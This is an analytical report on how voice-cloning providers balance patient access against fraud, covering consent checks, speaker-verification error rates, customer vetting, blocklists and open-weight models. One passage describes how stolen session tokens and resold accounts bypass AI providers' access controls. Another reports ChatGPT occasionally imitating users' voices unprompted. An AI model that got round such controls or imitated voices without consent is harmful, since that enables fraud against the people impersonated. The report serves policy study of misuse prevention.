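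A consent check is easier than searching hundreds of voices because it compares the speaker with only the uploaded voice. In one-to-one comparisons, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.7% with plain cosine scoring, and the specialised network had 7.7%. Kato cites an EER of 0.81% for ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb1, a standard collection of celebrity recordings. A provider relying on the VoxCeleb1 result might expect fewer than one error in a hundred but get about one in six with voice actors as customers.

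A provider could easily avoid some of these errors by asking speakers to read the consent sentence in the same style as the recording they upload. For example, an actor who uploads a recording of a cartoon villain could read the sentence in the villain's voice. Kato describes a study by Yamamoto and colleagues of ten female voice actors, in which the equal error rate was 2.60% when both recordings used the same speaking style and 25.10% when the styles differed.

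A single threshold also works less well for some speakers than for others. With the same threshold for everybody, ECAPA-TDNN wrongly rejected more than a fifth of genuine comparisons for 63% of the actors. In the identification test, among the 458 actors whose gender was listed, it got 24.5% of women's clips wrong but only 6.3% of men's. This gap disappeared with the specialised network, so a provider that measured errors separately for different groups might be able to fix such a problem.

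Kato recommends leaving uncertain cases to people. When ECAPA-TDNN gave no answer for the half of clips with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest fell from 13.3% to 4.4%. Reviewing that many cases would be a lot of work for a provider's staff, who would need more evidence than the recordings because people are poor at telling a clone from the real voice.

### Sensors that detect a moving mouth

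Sensors worn on the body can also establish that someone is really speaking. In *Beyond the Voice*, Ineza, Ullah and colleagues (2025) fixed motion sensors to the straps of a helmet, under the chin and along the jaw, and tested them on 43 people who talked while sitting, walking and climbing stairs. The median equal error rate (EER) for recognising a wearer from mouth movements was 1% or lower. They also describe an earlier system that used an earphone sensor to pick up jawbone vibrations, with an EER below 3% for 34 users.

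This system could suit the air traffic controllers and soldiers that Ineza and colleagues have in mind, who already wear headsets or helmets. It is less useful for a cloning service because it compares a wearer's movements with earlier measurements of that person, which a new customer would not have. It also cannot show whose voice is in an old family video. Motor neurone disease changes how the mouth moves, so a patient's earlier measurements might soon be out of date.

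### Patients whose speech has changed

A patient with slurred speech may fail the passphrase check before the software compares any voices. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites studies in which speech recognition often got more than 30% of words wrong for people with moderate dysarthria (slurred or weakened speech), and more than 60% in severe cases. If the software has a 70% chance of recognising each word and the errors are independent, it will recognise all of a six-word passphrase like xAI's only 12% of the time. If the chance is 40% per word, that falls to 0.4%.

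Providers could make this check much more forgiving at little risk. Accepting any four of the six words would raise those figures to about 74% and 18%. An old recording is still very unlikely to contain four randomly chosen words in the right order.

Matching the voice is harder to fix. Dysarthria alone may not be the problem, because slurred voices can still be distinctive. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* reported EERs of 2.91% for 85 adults with dysarthria and 3.12% for 85 healthy adults, with no significant difference. Kamel and colleagues also found similar rates for speakers with and without dysarthria in a smaller dataset, though both were above 30%. They averaged the rates across 12 models, five of which were not specifically trained to tell speakers apart, and they warn that they could not fully verify how their results were produced.

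When a patient uploads old recordings, the check has to compare the voice before the illness with the voice now. Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring this in *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*. They recorded two groups of six Dutch patients before and after surgery for tongue tumours. Marmor, Zulti and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of ordinary ageing in *VoxKnesset*, using up to 15 years of speeches by members of the Israeli parliament.

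| Change in the voice | Study | EER without the change | EER with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for mostly advanced tumours, within a month | Halpern and colleagues | 1.00% | 6.35% |
| The same surgery, after about six months | Halpern and colleagues | 1.00% | 3.50% |
| Surgery for early-stage tumours, after about six months | Halpern and colleagues | 0% | 0.13% |
| Fifteen years of ageing | Marmor and colleagues | 2.15% | 4.58% |

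Advanced surgery raised the error rate about sixfold within a month, while 15 years of ageing roughly doubled it. The surgical figures probably understate the difficulty for a cloning service, because they combine comparisons between recordings from before and after surgery with easier comparisons between recordings from the same period. A patient uploading old recordings would always need the before-and-after comparison. Errors were also more common among patients whose speech was less intelligible, and the study included nobody with severely impaired speech.

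None of these studies compares the current voice of someone with motor neurone disease to recordings made before the illness. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from two French speakers with the disease. As one speaker's impairment went from moderate to severe, the range of their vowel sounds shrank by 14%, and the contrast between sounds such as "b" and "p" weakened. A voice that keeps changing like this will probably match old recordings less and less, though two speakers are too few to tell how quickly.

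A patient could upload a recording from this week instead, which should match the consent statement, but the clone would sound slurred too.

The rise in EER understates the rise in false rejections for patients who upload old recordings. In Halpern and colleagues' data, surgery lowered scores for same-person pairs much more than it changed scores for different-person pairs. Suppose illness lowers every same-person score in the earlier example by 0.10 and leaves the others unchanged. The EER doubles from 10% to 20%, but at the provider's fixed threshold of 0.50, false rejections triple from 10% to 30%.

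The provider could lower the threshold to 0.40 for people who say they are ill, so that the software would again wrongly reject only one in ten patients. Misusers could also say they were ill, and at that threshold the software would accept three in ten of them instead of one in ten.

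## Vetting the customer and relying on people who can vouch

A provider that relaxes its voice check for patients can't tell from a recording who is a patient, so it has to vet the customer. Providers do this by approving an organisation and its plans for the voices, tying each account to a legal name or payment card, or relying on a charity or therapist who can confirm that the applicant is ill.

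### Approving an organisation and its purpose

Microsoft documents this approach in the most detail. It restricts voice cloning under a policy called Limited Access, which also covers custom video avatars and software that identifies faces. Only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible. The customer picks an intended use from a registration form, and approval covers only that use. Microsoft aims to reply within five to ten business days and rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. Organisations without an account team can fill in the same form, but they cannot request a team.

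Amrutha M (2026) reported in *Custom Avatar*, a question on Microsoft's help forum, hearing nothing after applying for the avatar feature. One Microsoft moderator replied that approval typically takes one to two weeks and sometimes longer. Another added that a customer with an account team could ask its contact there to speed up approval.

When Microsoft launched personal voice, its instant cloning feature, *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (Liao, 2023) listed only two approved uses. One was dubbing for entertainment, with the customer in sole control of the voices. The other was apps in which the customer decides what the voice can say, such as a smart speaker or a game. In these apps, the voice could not read out text written by users, and nobody could share the audio outside the app.

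The rule against reading users' text protects strongly against fraud, because a scammer needs the clone to say something specific. It also rules out communication aids, which read out whatever the patient types. Microsoft may have since relaxed the rule. The *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) lists voice support for people with speech impairments among the uses of a newer model, and the *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) lists assistive voice technologies for its successor. But both models also come with stock voices, so these lists don't show whether Microsoft would approve a cloned voice for a communication aid.

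Cloning with either model requires Limited Access approval and then a recorded consent statement. For MAI-Voice-2, the customer uploads the statement with a sample of 5 to 60 seconds. Someone who wants to misuse a cloned voice therefore has to get past both the customer review and the consent check.

The approved customer is often not the person whose voice the software copies. Microsoft aims personal voice at businesses that build apps in which users clone their own voices, and it makes those businesses do much of the policing. The April 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* requires them to:

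- give every user an account with strong authentication
- make users record a script inside the app, and change the script each time
- block existing recordings
- use technical controls to keep the voices within the approved purpose and types of output
- bind users to terms that let them clone only their own voice
- let users remove their voice at any time

This arrangement lets Microsoft review one business carefully instead of thousands of its users. But a company that makes communication aids could be approved, follow every rule and still be unable to help Sarah Ezekiel, because she had only an existing recording of her voice.

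OpenAI publishes much less about how it chooses customers. It does not define the "eligible customers" who may clone voices from recordings, or say how long a review takes. An approved organisation can create up to 20 voices this way, which is enough for a company with a few voice actors but not for a hospital that needs to clone one voice each for more than 20 patients.

Vetting by purpose tends to favour companies over individuals. A company has a contract, a reputation to lose and a product that a reviewer can compare with its application. It also spends enough to make the review worthwhile. A man who wants to talk to his family in his own voice has none of these things, although his purpose is clearer than most companies'.

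Ko Alex (2026), in *HOW TO USE MY VOICE FOR TEXT TO SPEECH*, asked on Microsoft's forum how to have text read aloud in their own voice. One reply was to register a use case, and another was to use voice typing in Windows, which does the opposite by turning speech into text. Microsoft has made some allowance for individuals. Its Custom Neural Voice Lite option let any customer of its speech service make a trial voice from their own recordings, but they had to apply with a use case to get full access.

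Companies are not necessarily more honest with speakers than other customers are. The studio that cloned a game actor's voice for small corrections could probably have supplied a work email address and a plausible purpose. Vetting a customer's purpose keeps out anonymous fraudsters better than it protects actors from the businesses that hire them.

### Names and payment cards

Individuals can pass an identity check, and it need not involve a long review. The provider asks for a passport or driving licence, or takes a card payment in the customer's name. This doesn't show what the customer wants the voice for, since fraudsters have passports and bank cards too. But it makes it harder for a banned customer to come back under another name, and it gives investigators somewhere to start.

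That works only if the name is real. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals can buy, for as little as $200, complete synthetic identities that can pass identity checks. One of the New Hampshire residents deceived by a suspected AI call paid $5,000, enough to buy 25 identities at that price. Someone who wants to embarrass a classmate is less likely to spend $200. An identity check therefore probably deters casual misusers much more than professionals, who do most of the financial harm.

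The check also burdens honest customers. Some people have no suitable document or card, and others will not want to send a copy of their passport to a company that also holds a model of their voice. A thief who stole both would be well equipped to impersonate the customer.

### Asking someone who can confirm the illness

ElevenLabs' Impact Program relies on outside organisations to decide which patients get free access. Leibowitz, in *Expanding access*, describes the route for people with permanent speech change or loss, and the International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *How To Apply for the ElevenLabs Impact Program* (2026) takes applicants through it:

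1. The patient creates a free ElevenLabs account and chooses a partner organisation that covers their country and condition.
2. The website opens a partly completed email to that partner. The patient attaches evidence of the condition, such as a doctor's letter, and adds the contact details of a speech therapist or another health professional.
3. The patient sends the email, returns to the website and clicks a button to confirm.
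4. The partner approves or rejects the application within a day or two, giving a reason for any rejection. ElevenLabs then upgrades the approved accounts.

Patients get a five-year renewable licence without giving card details. The lifetime access ElevenLabs has promised therefore depends on renewals, although patients keep their data if a licence expires. Clinicians can get one-year renewable licences to clone their own voices and show patients how the process works. They apply as "Clinicians/Staff" instead of through a partner.

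A speech therapist or a charity for a specific disease knows what a genuine application looks like. The medical evidence is also a good signal in Spence's sense, because real patients can get it more easily than impostors can. The documents go to the therapist or charity, so ElevenLabs learns that a patient qualifies without seeing the medical file.

The privacy protection is weaker for patients with only old recordings. TalkLink's *Eleven Labs* (2025) gives the rules for a partner in New Zealand. Patients who use existing audio, or who need someone to verify their clone manually, must fill in another form and send identification, such as a passport or driving licence, to ElevenLabs. Unlike most providers, ElevenLabs therefore gives people who cannot speak an alternative to recording a consent statement. But neither a passport nor a diagnosis proves that the voice in an old video is the patient's.

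A therapist who heard the patient speak before the illness progressed could confirm that. Some partners involve therapists more closely than others. The MSA Trust, a British charity for multiple system atrophy, which can also affect speech, requires applicants to register with it and have their therapist help with cloning and uploading, according to its *Voice Banking*. MND NSW's *ElevenLabs Voice Banking Voucher available from FlexEquip* describes an Australian route in which the therapist refers the patient, who then receives a single-use voucher.

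Charities can also control access at more than one point. For Acapela's voice banking, the MND Association first approves a patient's account so that recording can begin. When the patient has finished recording, the charity approves the creation of the voice. The charity uses this second approval to release funding, but a provider could also use it to have someone listen to the recordings.

| Scheme | Who can get in | Review time | What the applicant hands over |
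|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Limited Access | Organisations with an account team and an approved use | 5–10 business days, sometimes longer | Work email address and intended use |
| OpenAI recorded voices | "Eligible customers", through the sales team | Not stated | Not stated, apart from the recordings |
| Identity or payment check | Anyone with accepted documents or a card | Depends on the provider | Legal name, with an identity document or card details |
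| ElevenLabs Impact Program (route for speech loss) | Patients with permanent speech change or loss, and their clinicians | A day or two for patients | Patients: medical evidence to the partner, plus identification to ElevenLabs in some cases |

A patient with a week until surgery on her tongue could use the Impact Program, but she might still be waiting for Microsoft when she has the operation. The program's short review depends on the patient already having medical evidence and a health professional to name. The MND Association tells people without a speech therapist to ask their doctor or care team for a referral, which takes time. A patient whose speech changes before diagnosis may not have any medical evidence to attach yet.

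The program's entry rule can make this worse. According to the International Alliance, an applicant's condition must already have permanently changed their speech, but the best time to record is before that happens. A patient turned down for applying too early could record herself on a phone and upload the recordings later, but by then she might need the manual check for old recordings. A few months earlier, she could have read a sentence aloud instead. TalkLink's rules mention only a diagnosis, so partners may not all apply the speech requirement strictly.

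Leibowitz tells patients whose diagnosis isn't covered by a listed charity to apply through University College London, which accepts all conditions affecting the voice from anywhere in the world. This makes the program much more inclusive, but a reviewer there may have to judge a medical letter from a country and hospital they know nothing about, and a fraudster could choose to apply through the university for that reason. The reviewer can also contact the health professional named in the application, which is more useful than relying on the letter alone.

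The patient route covers only people with medical reasons. Through the same program, ElevenLabs also gives free access to nonprofits, professors and their students, but a commercial narrator who wants to correct an audiobook belongs to none of these groups. A deaf person who wants a clone with a softer accent might have trouble showing a "change" in their speech. TalkLink accepts only adults, so a twelve-year-old facing surgery would have to find another partner.

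Determined fraudsters have little reason to apply through a charity, because they can buy voice cloning from ElevenLabs with an ordinary account. That makes it hard to judge how well vouching would keep them out. The program is mainly a check on who gets the service for free. If ElevenLabs made a charity's approval the only way to clone a voice, many more people would forge doctors' letters, and the partner charities would need more than a day or two to review them.

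A charity that vouches for patients fails someone it exists to help if it rejects a genuine one, while the harm from approving a fraudster falls mostly on strangers. This should make charities lenient, which helps offset a provider's temptation to refuse difficult cases. A provider could keep that leniency in check by auditing a sample of approvals and dropping partners that repeatedly approve people who misuse the tool.

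### Excluding a place

Some people cannot get access because of their location, whatever evidence they have. xAI's documentation in May 2026 listed Custom Voices as available only in the United States, except Illinois, and it still excluded Illinois in June.

xAI's documentation gives no reason. Enterprise DNA, a business website, attributes the exclusion to the state's biometric privacy rules, and that is the most likely explanation. Before collecting biometric data in Illinois, a company must give written notice, get a written release and publish a policy on keeping and destroying the data, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. With one violation for each of 10,000 speakers, a company could owe between $10 million and $50 million.

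xAI's consent check may increase this risk more than the cloning does. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but software may create one when it analyses pitch, tone and other characteristics to identify a speaker. xAI's check may do this, since The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature* describes it as a comparison of voice characteristics. A customer could sign a release for the use of their own voice. But if a misuser uploaded a stranger's voice, the software would have to analyse it to discover the mismatch, and the stranger would have signed nothing.

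How the law applies to cloning itself is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *State Privacy Laws Poised to Fight Unauthorized Voice Cloning* (2024) notes that individuals can sue under the Illinois law but that its case law did not explicitly address voice cloning. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that Illinois also has rules against unauthorised digital replicas. Those rules might have influenced xAI, but they seem a weaker explanation, because California has legislation on digital replicas too and xAI does not exclude California.

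Whatever the reason, excluding a state doesn't separate patients from misusers. Illinois has nearly 13 million people, so at the worldwide rate about 200 of them develop motor neurone disease each year. None of them can use xAI's service while they live there. A fraudster in Indiana can still try to clone the voice of someone in Chicago and use it to call her mother.

### Fuller access for security and biology researchers

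AI companies have a similar problem with security and biology researchers, who sometimes need help that a model would normally refuse. For example, a researcher's request for help testing an attack on a piece of software may look just like an attacker's. In 2026, companies ran programmes that vetted these researchers and gave those they approved fuller access. Employers, laboratories and published work make it easier to check a researcher's purpose than a private customer's. But independent researchers can be at a disadvantage, much like patients who want to clone a voice and have no organisation supporting them.

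Approved patients need much less access than approved security researchers. A researcher may need help with many systems and methods, so a provider has trouble spotting misuse from the requests alone. Most patients need only one voice, their own. A provider could therefore approve a patient for a single voice, have a therapist confirm whose it is, and require a new review for any other. This would protect against dishonest applicants and anyone who later took over the account, because a fraudster who wants to imitate a stranger's son has no use for the patient's voice.

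### Resold and stolen accounts

Vetting usually happens once, but a customer may use the account for years. In that time, the customer can sell access to it, or someone can steal it. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* about illegal resellers who trade in this kind of access. The software used in the cyberattacks the agency described had also passed to new users. Martin quotes the agency as saying that the tools were "originally designed for red teaming", which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

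*Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) summarises a study of how the black market for AI access works, by Okta, a company that sells login security. Malware on a customer's computer copies the session tokens that keep a browser logged in. A thief with a valid token can take over the session without a password or a second login check, so the provider still sees an approved customer.

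Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and found thousands of tokens that still worked, along with several dozen API keys, which let software use an account. Many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins, so the number of tokens doesn't show how many AI accounts were stolen. Okta also found "Poison Claude", a service that reportedly used promotional cloud credits to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models and had almost 900 active users.

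Discounts in Okta's study sometimes reached 70–90%. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%. At that rate, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers guarantee access and supply a free new login if the AI company bans the first, so a ban only interrupts their customers' access.

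This evidence concerns AI models in general and doesn't measure the resale of voice cloning accounts. Okta also has a commercial interest in describing stolen logins as a serious problem. But the methods would work on any online service, and even a low rate of theft adds up. If a provider approved 500 honest organisations and thieves gained access to 2% of the uncompromised accounts each year, they would have accessed about 29 accounts after three years, even though the provider approved every organisation correctly.

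The damage from a stolen account depends on what the provider still checks after approval. A thief with an xAI Enterprise customer's API key could upload a stranger's voice without any proof of consent, while one with an OpenAI customer's key would still need a matching consent recording. Providers that waive other checks for approved customers make those customers' accounts more valuable to steal.

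Limits on the number of voices don't fully prevent resale. xAI allows each team 30 custom voices, but a team that reaches the limit can delete one and make another, so a reseller could make voices for a series of buyers. MND NSW's single-use voucher is harder to resell because nobody can redeem it twice, though a patient could still share the account it unlocks.

Repeating the vetting would catch some accounts that have changed hands. Microsoft reserves the right to make customers verify their information again, which is routine for a company. But sending new medical evidence every year would burden a patient whose condition is getting worse, and the provider would learn little from it because motor neurone disease is permanent. A provider could instead look for changes in how the patient uses the account. If the account has produced one voice for two years and someone then uploads recordings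 of ten other people, the provider has good reason to pause the new clones and contact the therapist, while leaving the patient's own voice switched on.

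## Withholding the capability, or offering a narrower one

A provider can avoid vetting customers by not selling voice cloning, or by selling a narrower product that is hard to use on a stranger's voice. OpenAI has done both. It built Voice Engine in late 2022 and gradually widened access to it over the next four years.

### OpenAI's steps from 2022 to 2026

| Date | What OpenAI offered | What it still withheld |
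|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | ChatGPT speaking in the voices of hired actors | Any other voice |
| November 2023 | Six preset voices for developers | Voices from developers' own samples |
| March 2024 | Cloning for a few chosen partners | Cloning for everyone else |
| December 2025 | Cloning for eligible customers | Cloning for individuals and unapproved companies |
| October 2026 | Designed voices for every API customer | The likeness of a real person, except for eligible customers |

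OpenAI came close to a wider release in early 2024. According to BGR, citing TechCrunch, the company planned to open voice cloning on March 7 to 100 developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or showed "innovative and responsible" uses. It had already set prices, but it postponed the launch. On March 29 it presented Voice Engine to the public without letting anyone sign up.

Two months after the Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, OpenAI cited the risk of misuse in an election year as its reason for withholding its voice-cloning model. But Fortune (2024) pointed out that several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, so withholding OpenAI's model would not make the capability unavailable.

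Besides Livox and the Lifespan health system, OpenAI's preview partners included Age of Learning, Dimagi and HeyGen. Age of Learning used the model to make voice-overs for children's lessons, and Dimagi used it to give community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. HeyGen used it to translate videos in the speaker's own voice. Patients at Lifespan could join its pilot, but patients elsewhere had no way to apply because partners could not let individuals create their own voices.

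OpenAI also used the preview to argue for changes outside the company, such as getting banks to stop using voices as passwords and teaching the public what synthetic speech could do. It had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since summer 2023. Delaying a release is worth more if other people use the time to prepare, and it is hard to tell whether the preview made any of them prepare faster.

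In March 2025, Neowin quoted OpenAI as saying it was "exploring ways" to let developers bring their own voices. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives December 15 that year as the date of release to eligible customers, three years after the company built the model. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, presented the product as a way for organisations to speak to customers in their "unique brand voice", for example through a support agent or a brand avatar. The preview had prominently featured patients and non-verbal people, but the product was aimed at companies.

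The long delay probably prevented little fraud, because fraudsters could use the start-ups' products. It probably did most patients little harm, because they could use those products too, but a patient who needed something only Voice Engine did well would have gone without it. In 2024, that may have included working from 15 seconds of old audio.

### Microsoft's and Meta's withheld models

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could generate speech in the style of a sample and edit existing recordings. Meta withheld the model and its code, citing "the potential risks of misuse", according to Biometric Update.

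Microsoft did the same with VALL-E 2, which copies a voice from a few seconds of speech. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* reports that it was the first such system to reach "human parity", meaning that its output scored better than real recordings for naturalness, similarity to the speaker and accuracy of the words on two standard speech datasets. Those results don't show that it could copy anyone perfectly from a noisy voicemail. Microsoft suggested that the work could help people with ALS or with aphasia, a language impairment often caused by a stroke. In July 2026 the company still had "no plans" to put VALL-E 2 in a product or give the public access.

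Microsoft still offered voice cloning through other products. It had launched personal voice for approved businesses in 2023, and it later sold cloning through its MAI-Voice models. It also published the two techniques behind VALL-E 2's improvement, so other laboratories could use them. One stops the model getting stuck in a loop of repeated sounds, and the other shortens the sequences it has to process. In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a different cloning model that anyone could download anonymously the same day, while a business that wanted cloning from Microsoft's cloud service had to fill in a form and wait a week or two. The number of models a company withholds is therefore a poor measure of how restrictive it is.

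### Preset voices

Preset voices don't let customers choose whom to copy. They suit a publisher that needs a pleasant reader or a developer building a telephone assistant, but they don't help a narrator correcting her own audiobook or a patient who wants to sound like himself. The range of preset voices has grown, and OpenAI now offers 13 in its text-to-speech service.

The public can mistake a preset voice for someone else's even when the provider hired a consenting actor to record it. VentureBeat recalls OpenAI's dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson, who objected in 2024 that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers.

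Restricting users to preset voices is also less secure when the underlying model can produce any voice. OpenAI limited GPT-4o, which generates speech directly, to voices recorded by actors, but TechRadar's *It's not an echo* reported in 2024 that in rare cases ChatGPT could start imitating the user without being asked. The model still had the capability, so preventing its use depended on training and filters.

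OpenAI seems to control this better in GPT-Live, the successor that powers ChatGPT's spoken conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that when testers tried to make the model clone voices and impersonate people, it followed the rules on both by default. The card gives no failure rate, so readers can't tell how often a determined user might succeed.

### Designed voices

Developers can make a designed voice with OpenAI's service by describing its accent, age, pitch, texture and pace. The model generates a matching voice, which the developer can save and reuse. Creating one is free, and each organisation can have up to 100, compared with 20 made from recordings. OpenAI forbids requests for a named person or a fictional character. It also warns that voices may not be unique, so two companies could end up with similar ones.

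This gives a call centre nearly everything it needs. It might do the same for someone who has never spoken and wants a voice of her own rather than a stock voice that many other people use. SpeakUnique, one of the services on the MND Association's chart, charges £300 for its "voice design" option and £175 to build a voice from the customer's recordings. That suggests some people with impaired speech will pay for a personal voice even when it isn't a copy of their old one.

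OpenAI's designed voices are a poor fit for non-speaking people. They work with GPT-Live, which holds conversations, but not with the text-to-speech service, which reads out the text it receives and is what a communication aid needs. OpenAI also bans children's voices, so a non-speaking eight-year-old would have to sound like an adult. The ban has an obvious purpose, but it excludes children whom a designed voice could otherwise serve very well.

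Designed voices do little to prevent frauds that don't require imitating a particular person. Since November 2, 2026, every organisation on OpenAI's platform has been able to use GPT-Live for outgoing phone calls. A fraudster posing as a bank's security department needs a calm, competent voice, and OpenAI's instructions give a similar voice as an example. As with swatting, consent checks are irrelevant because no one's voice is being copied, so the provider has to rely on monitoring the calls and banning the account.

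### Cloning on the user's own device

Apple's Personal Voice copies a real person's voice, but only if that person reads a set of phrases aloud to the device (150 phrases until Apple cut the number to 10 in 2025). The iPhone, iPad or Mac then builds the voice itself instead of sending the recordings to a cloning service. A fraudster can't upload a clip from social media and would have to persuade the victim to read the phrases into the fraudster's device.

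Apple's approach protects speakers well without asking for identity documents or medical letters. It costs nothing and creates no central store of voices for a thief to steal. But Apple can't watch for misuse, so the protection depends on the speaker having to read the phrases in person. The remaining risk comes mostly from people close to the speaker, such as a relative who knows the passcode and types a message for the device to say in the speaker's voice.

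The design of Apple's Personal Voice best protects speakers, but it excludes many of the people who most need a clone. It best suits an English speaker with a recent diagnosis and an iPhone. Sarah Ezekiel could not have used it, because she had long since lost her speech. The cancer patients in Bengaluru who spoke Kannada or Tamil could not have used it either, since the MND Association's chart lists only English and Mandarin for Personal Voice. The same chart lists 32 languages for ElevenLabs, whose voices work with communication software on Windows and Android as well as on Apple's devices.

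### Dubbing the person in the video

A dubbing tool can take both the voice and the words from one video. HeyGen's software, which uses Voice Engine, translates what a speaker said and speaks the translation in the same voice, keeping the speaker's native accent. If users cannot enter any other text, a stranger's video gives them only the stranger's own words in another language. That may still infringe the stranger's rights, but a scammer could not use it to fake a call asking for bail money.

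Translation software makes mistakes, and an honest film company needs to correct them. But if users can rewrite lines freely, the tool becomes an ordinary voice cloning service. A provider could allow only small corrections and use software to check that each new line keeps the original meaning. The tool would also have to tell speakers apart. Otherwise, a misuser could record his own script over someone else's interview, and the tool might produce his words in that person's voice.

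Creators who want to reach viewers abroad lose very little under these limits. But the narrator who misread a sentence can't use a dubbing tool to correct it, because the words she needs are not in the recording. The tool is also no use to patients, who need a voice that can say anything.

### Blocklists of public figures

A blocklist prevents the product from cloning certain people's voices and leaves it unchanged for almost everyone. In its 2024 preview, OpenAI recommended a "no-go voice list" that detects when a new voice is too similar to a prominent figure's. ElevenLabs blocks celebrities and other "high risk voices".

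In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's audit, ElevenLabs blocked every attempt to copy the five British and American politicians but none of the attempts to copy the other three. A blocklist can work very well for the people on it, but it does not protect anyone else, such as the Baltimore school principal or a grandchild whose voice a scammer might want to copy.

Making the list longer creates another problem. If the software has a chance *q* of wrongly matching an innocent customer to any one listed voice, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match on a list of *N* voices is:

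1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With *q* at 0.1%, a list of 20 voices would wrongly block about 2% of innocent customers, but a list of 500 would block 39%. The provider would have to reduce *q* to 0.01% to cut that to about 5%. It could do so by demanding a closer match, but then it would miss more poor copies of the politicians. This is why a provider can't add everyone who asks to the list.

The listed people can be legitimate users too. A senator with motor neurone disease might want to bank her voice, and a film star might want to dub himself. A well-known person is easy to recognise on a video call, so a provider could make these exceptions with little effort. Impressionists and customers who happen to sound like a celebrity would need a different form of appeal, because the software has wrongly matched their own voices to someone else.

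### What anyone can download

All of these products depend on misusers being unable to get ordinary cloning elsewhere. Open-weight speech models are an obvious alternative source, but not all of them can clone a voice. Cloning usually needs an encoder, which turns a recording into the numbers that steer the generated speech. A publisher can withhold the encoder and release the rest of the model with ready-made numbers for a set of approved voices.

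| Model | Released | Can a downloader clone a new voice? | Publisher's main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | July 2025 | No | Encoder withheld |
| VibeVoice | August 2025 | Yes | Microsoft removed the code after 11 days |
| Voxtral TTS | March 2026 | No | Encoder withheld |
| Pocket TTS | By April 2026 | Yes | A second version without cloning |

The French laboratory Kyutai (2025) withheld the encoder for its first model "to prevent abuse". It had considered watermarking the audio instead, but says that users of an open model can easily switch a watermark off. In its early experiments, every watermark used by existing speech models also disappeared when the audio was compressed and decompressed with Kyutai's own software.

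Under the restriction, people who wanted to use their own voices, including patients who had lost theirs, had no official way to do so without making them public. They had to donate a recording, and under the donation project's privacy policy, Kyutai publishes the recording and its numerical version in an open dataset.

Kyutai later went from withholding voice cloning to giving it away in less than a year. Its Pocket TTS model has just 100 million parameters, starts with a single command, and runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Kyutai invites people who run it on their own machines to clone a voice "from any audio sample".

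The French company Mistral has withheld the encoder for its Voxtral TTS model. The downloadable files come with 20 preset voices, and vLLM's guide to running the model, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, warns that trying to clone a voice with them produces an error message. Mistral offers cloning from three seconds of audio on its own platform. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports the company's finding that listeners preferred its clones to those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. That result applies to the hosted service, so it isn't evidence of what people can do with the downloaded files. Mistral also has a commercial reason to withhold the encoder, since customers who want cloning have to pay for it.

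VibeVoice is the clearest case of a publisher trying to take a model back. Microsoft released the model on August 25, 2025, and removed the code on September 5 after finding people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" (*VibeVoice*, 2025). Microsoft's page doesn't describe those uses. The page continued to link to the model's weights, and other people had copies. A larger version was still available on Hugging Face in August 2026.

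Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* gives the few dozen lines of code needed to clone a voice. The model has nine billion parameters and takes up about 18 GB of memory, so it needs a powerful graphics card or a rented server. The page also lists safeguards, including a spoken disclaimer in every file, a hidden watermark and a log of requests. These make sense for a hosted service, but when the model runs on a user's own computer, the publisher can't see the requests, and anyone with an audio editor can cut out the disclaimer. The terms forbid impersonation without "explicit, recorded consent", but the publisher relies on users to comply and doesn't ask them to confirm that they have consent.

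The Bengaluru hospital made its clones with an open-weight model, and they generally resembled the patients' voices closely. Since open-weight cloning is good enough for a patient, it is surely good enough for a one-minute call on a bad phone line.

### Whether an easier tool still matters

A refused misuser with some technical skill can therefore clone a voice at home. But refusal would be pointless only if nearly all refused misusers did so. Some people quickly misused VibeVoice, an open-weight model, but we don't know from this case how many of them had first been turned away by an online service.

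Some evidence suggests that most people don't bother to look elsewhere. ElevenLabs has millions of users, while Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech*, the lab's collection of models on Hugging Face, showed about 32,600 downloads of Pocket TTS in April 2026 and about 35,800 of the version that cannot clone voices. These figures are a rough guide at best, because one download can serve many people and one person's software can download a model many times. Evidence from other markets also suggests that inconvenience deters people. When CivitAI banned models of real people, about 15% as many turned up on Hugging Face, and the booter sites that came back after police seizures had lost most of their traffic.

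None of this was measured on voice fraudsters, and until recently that would have been nearly impossible. When Consumer Reports ran its tests in 2025, several commercial services still accepted a ticked box as proof of consent, so a fraudster had no reason to install anything. Even if every known scam had used a commercial service, we still wouldn't know what scammers would do if all of those services refused them. Speechify's switch to verified consent in September 2026 could let us find out, but only if investigators can identify which tool made the audio in cases before and after the change.

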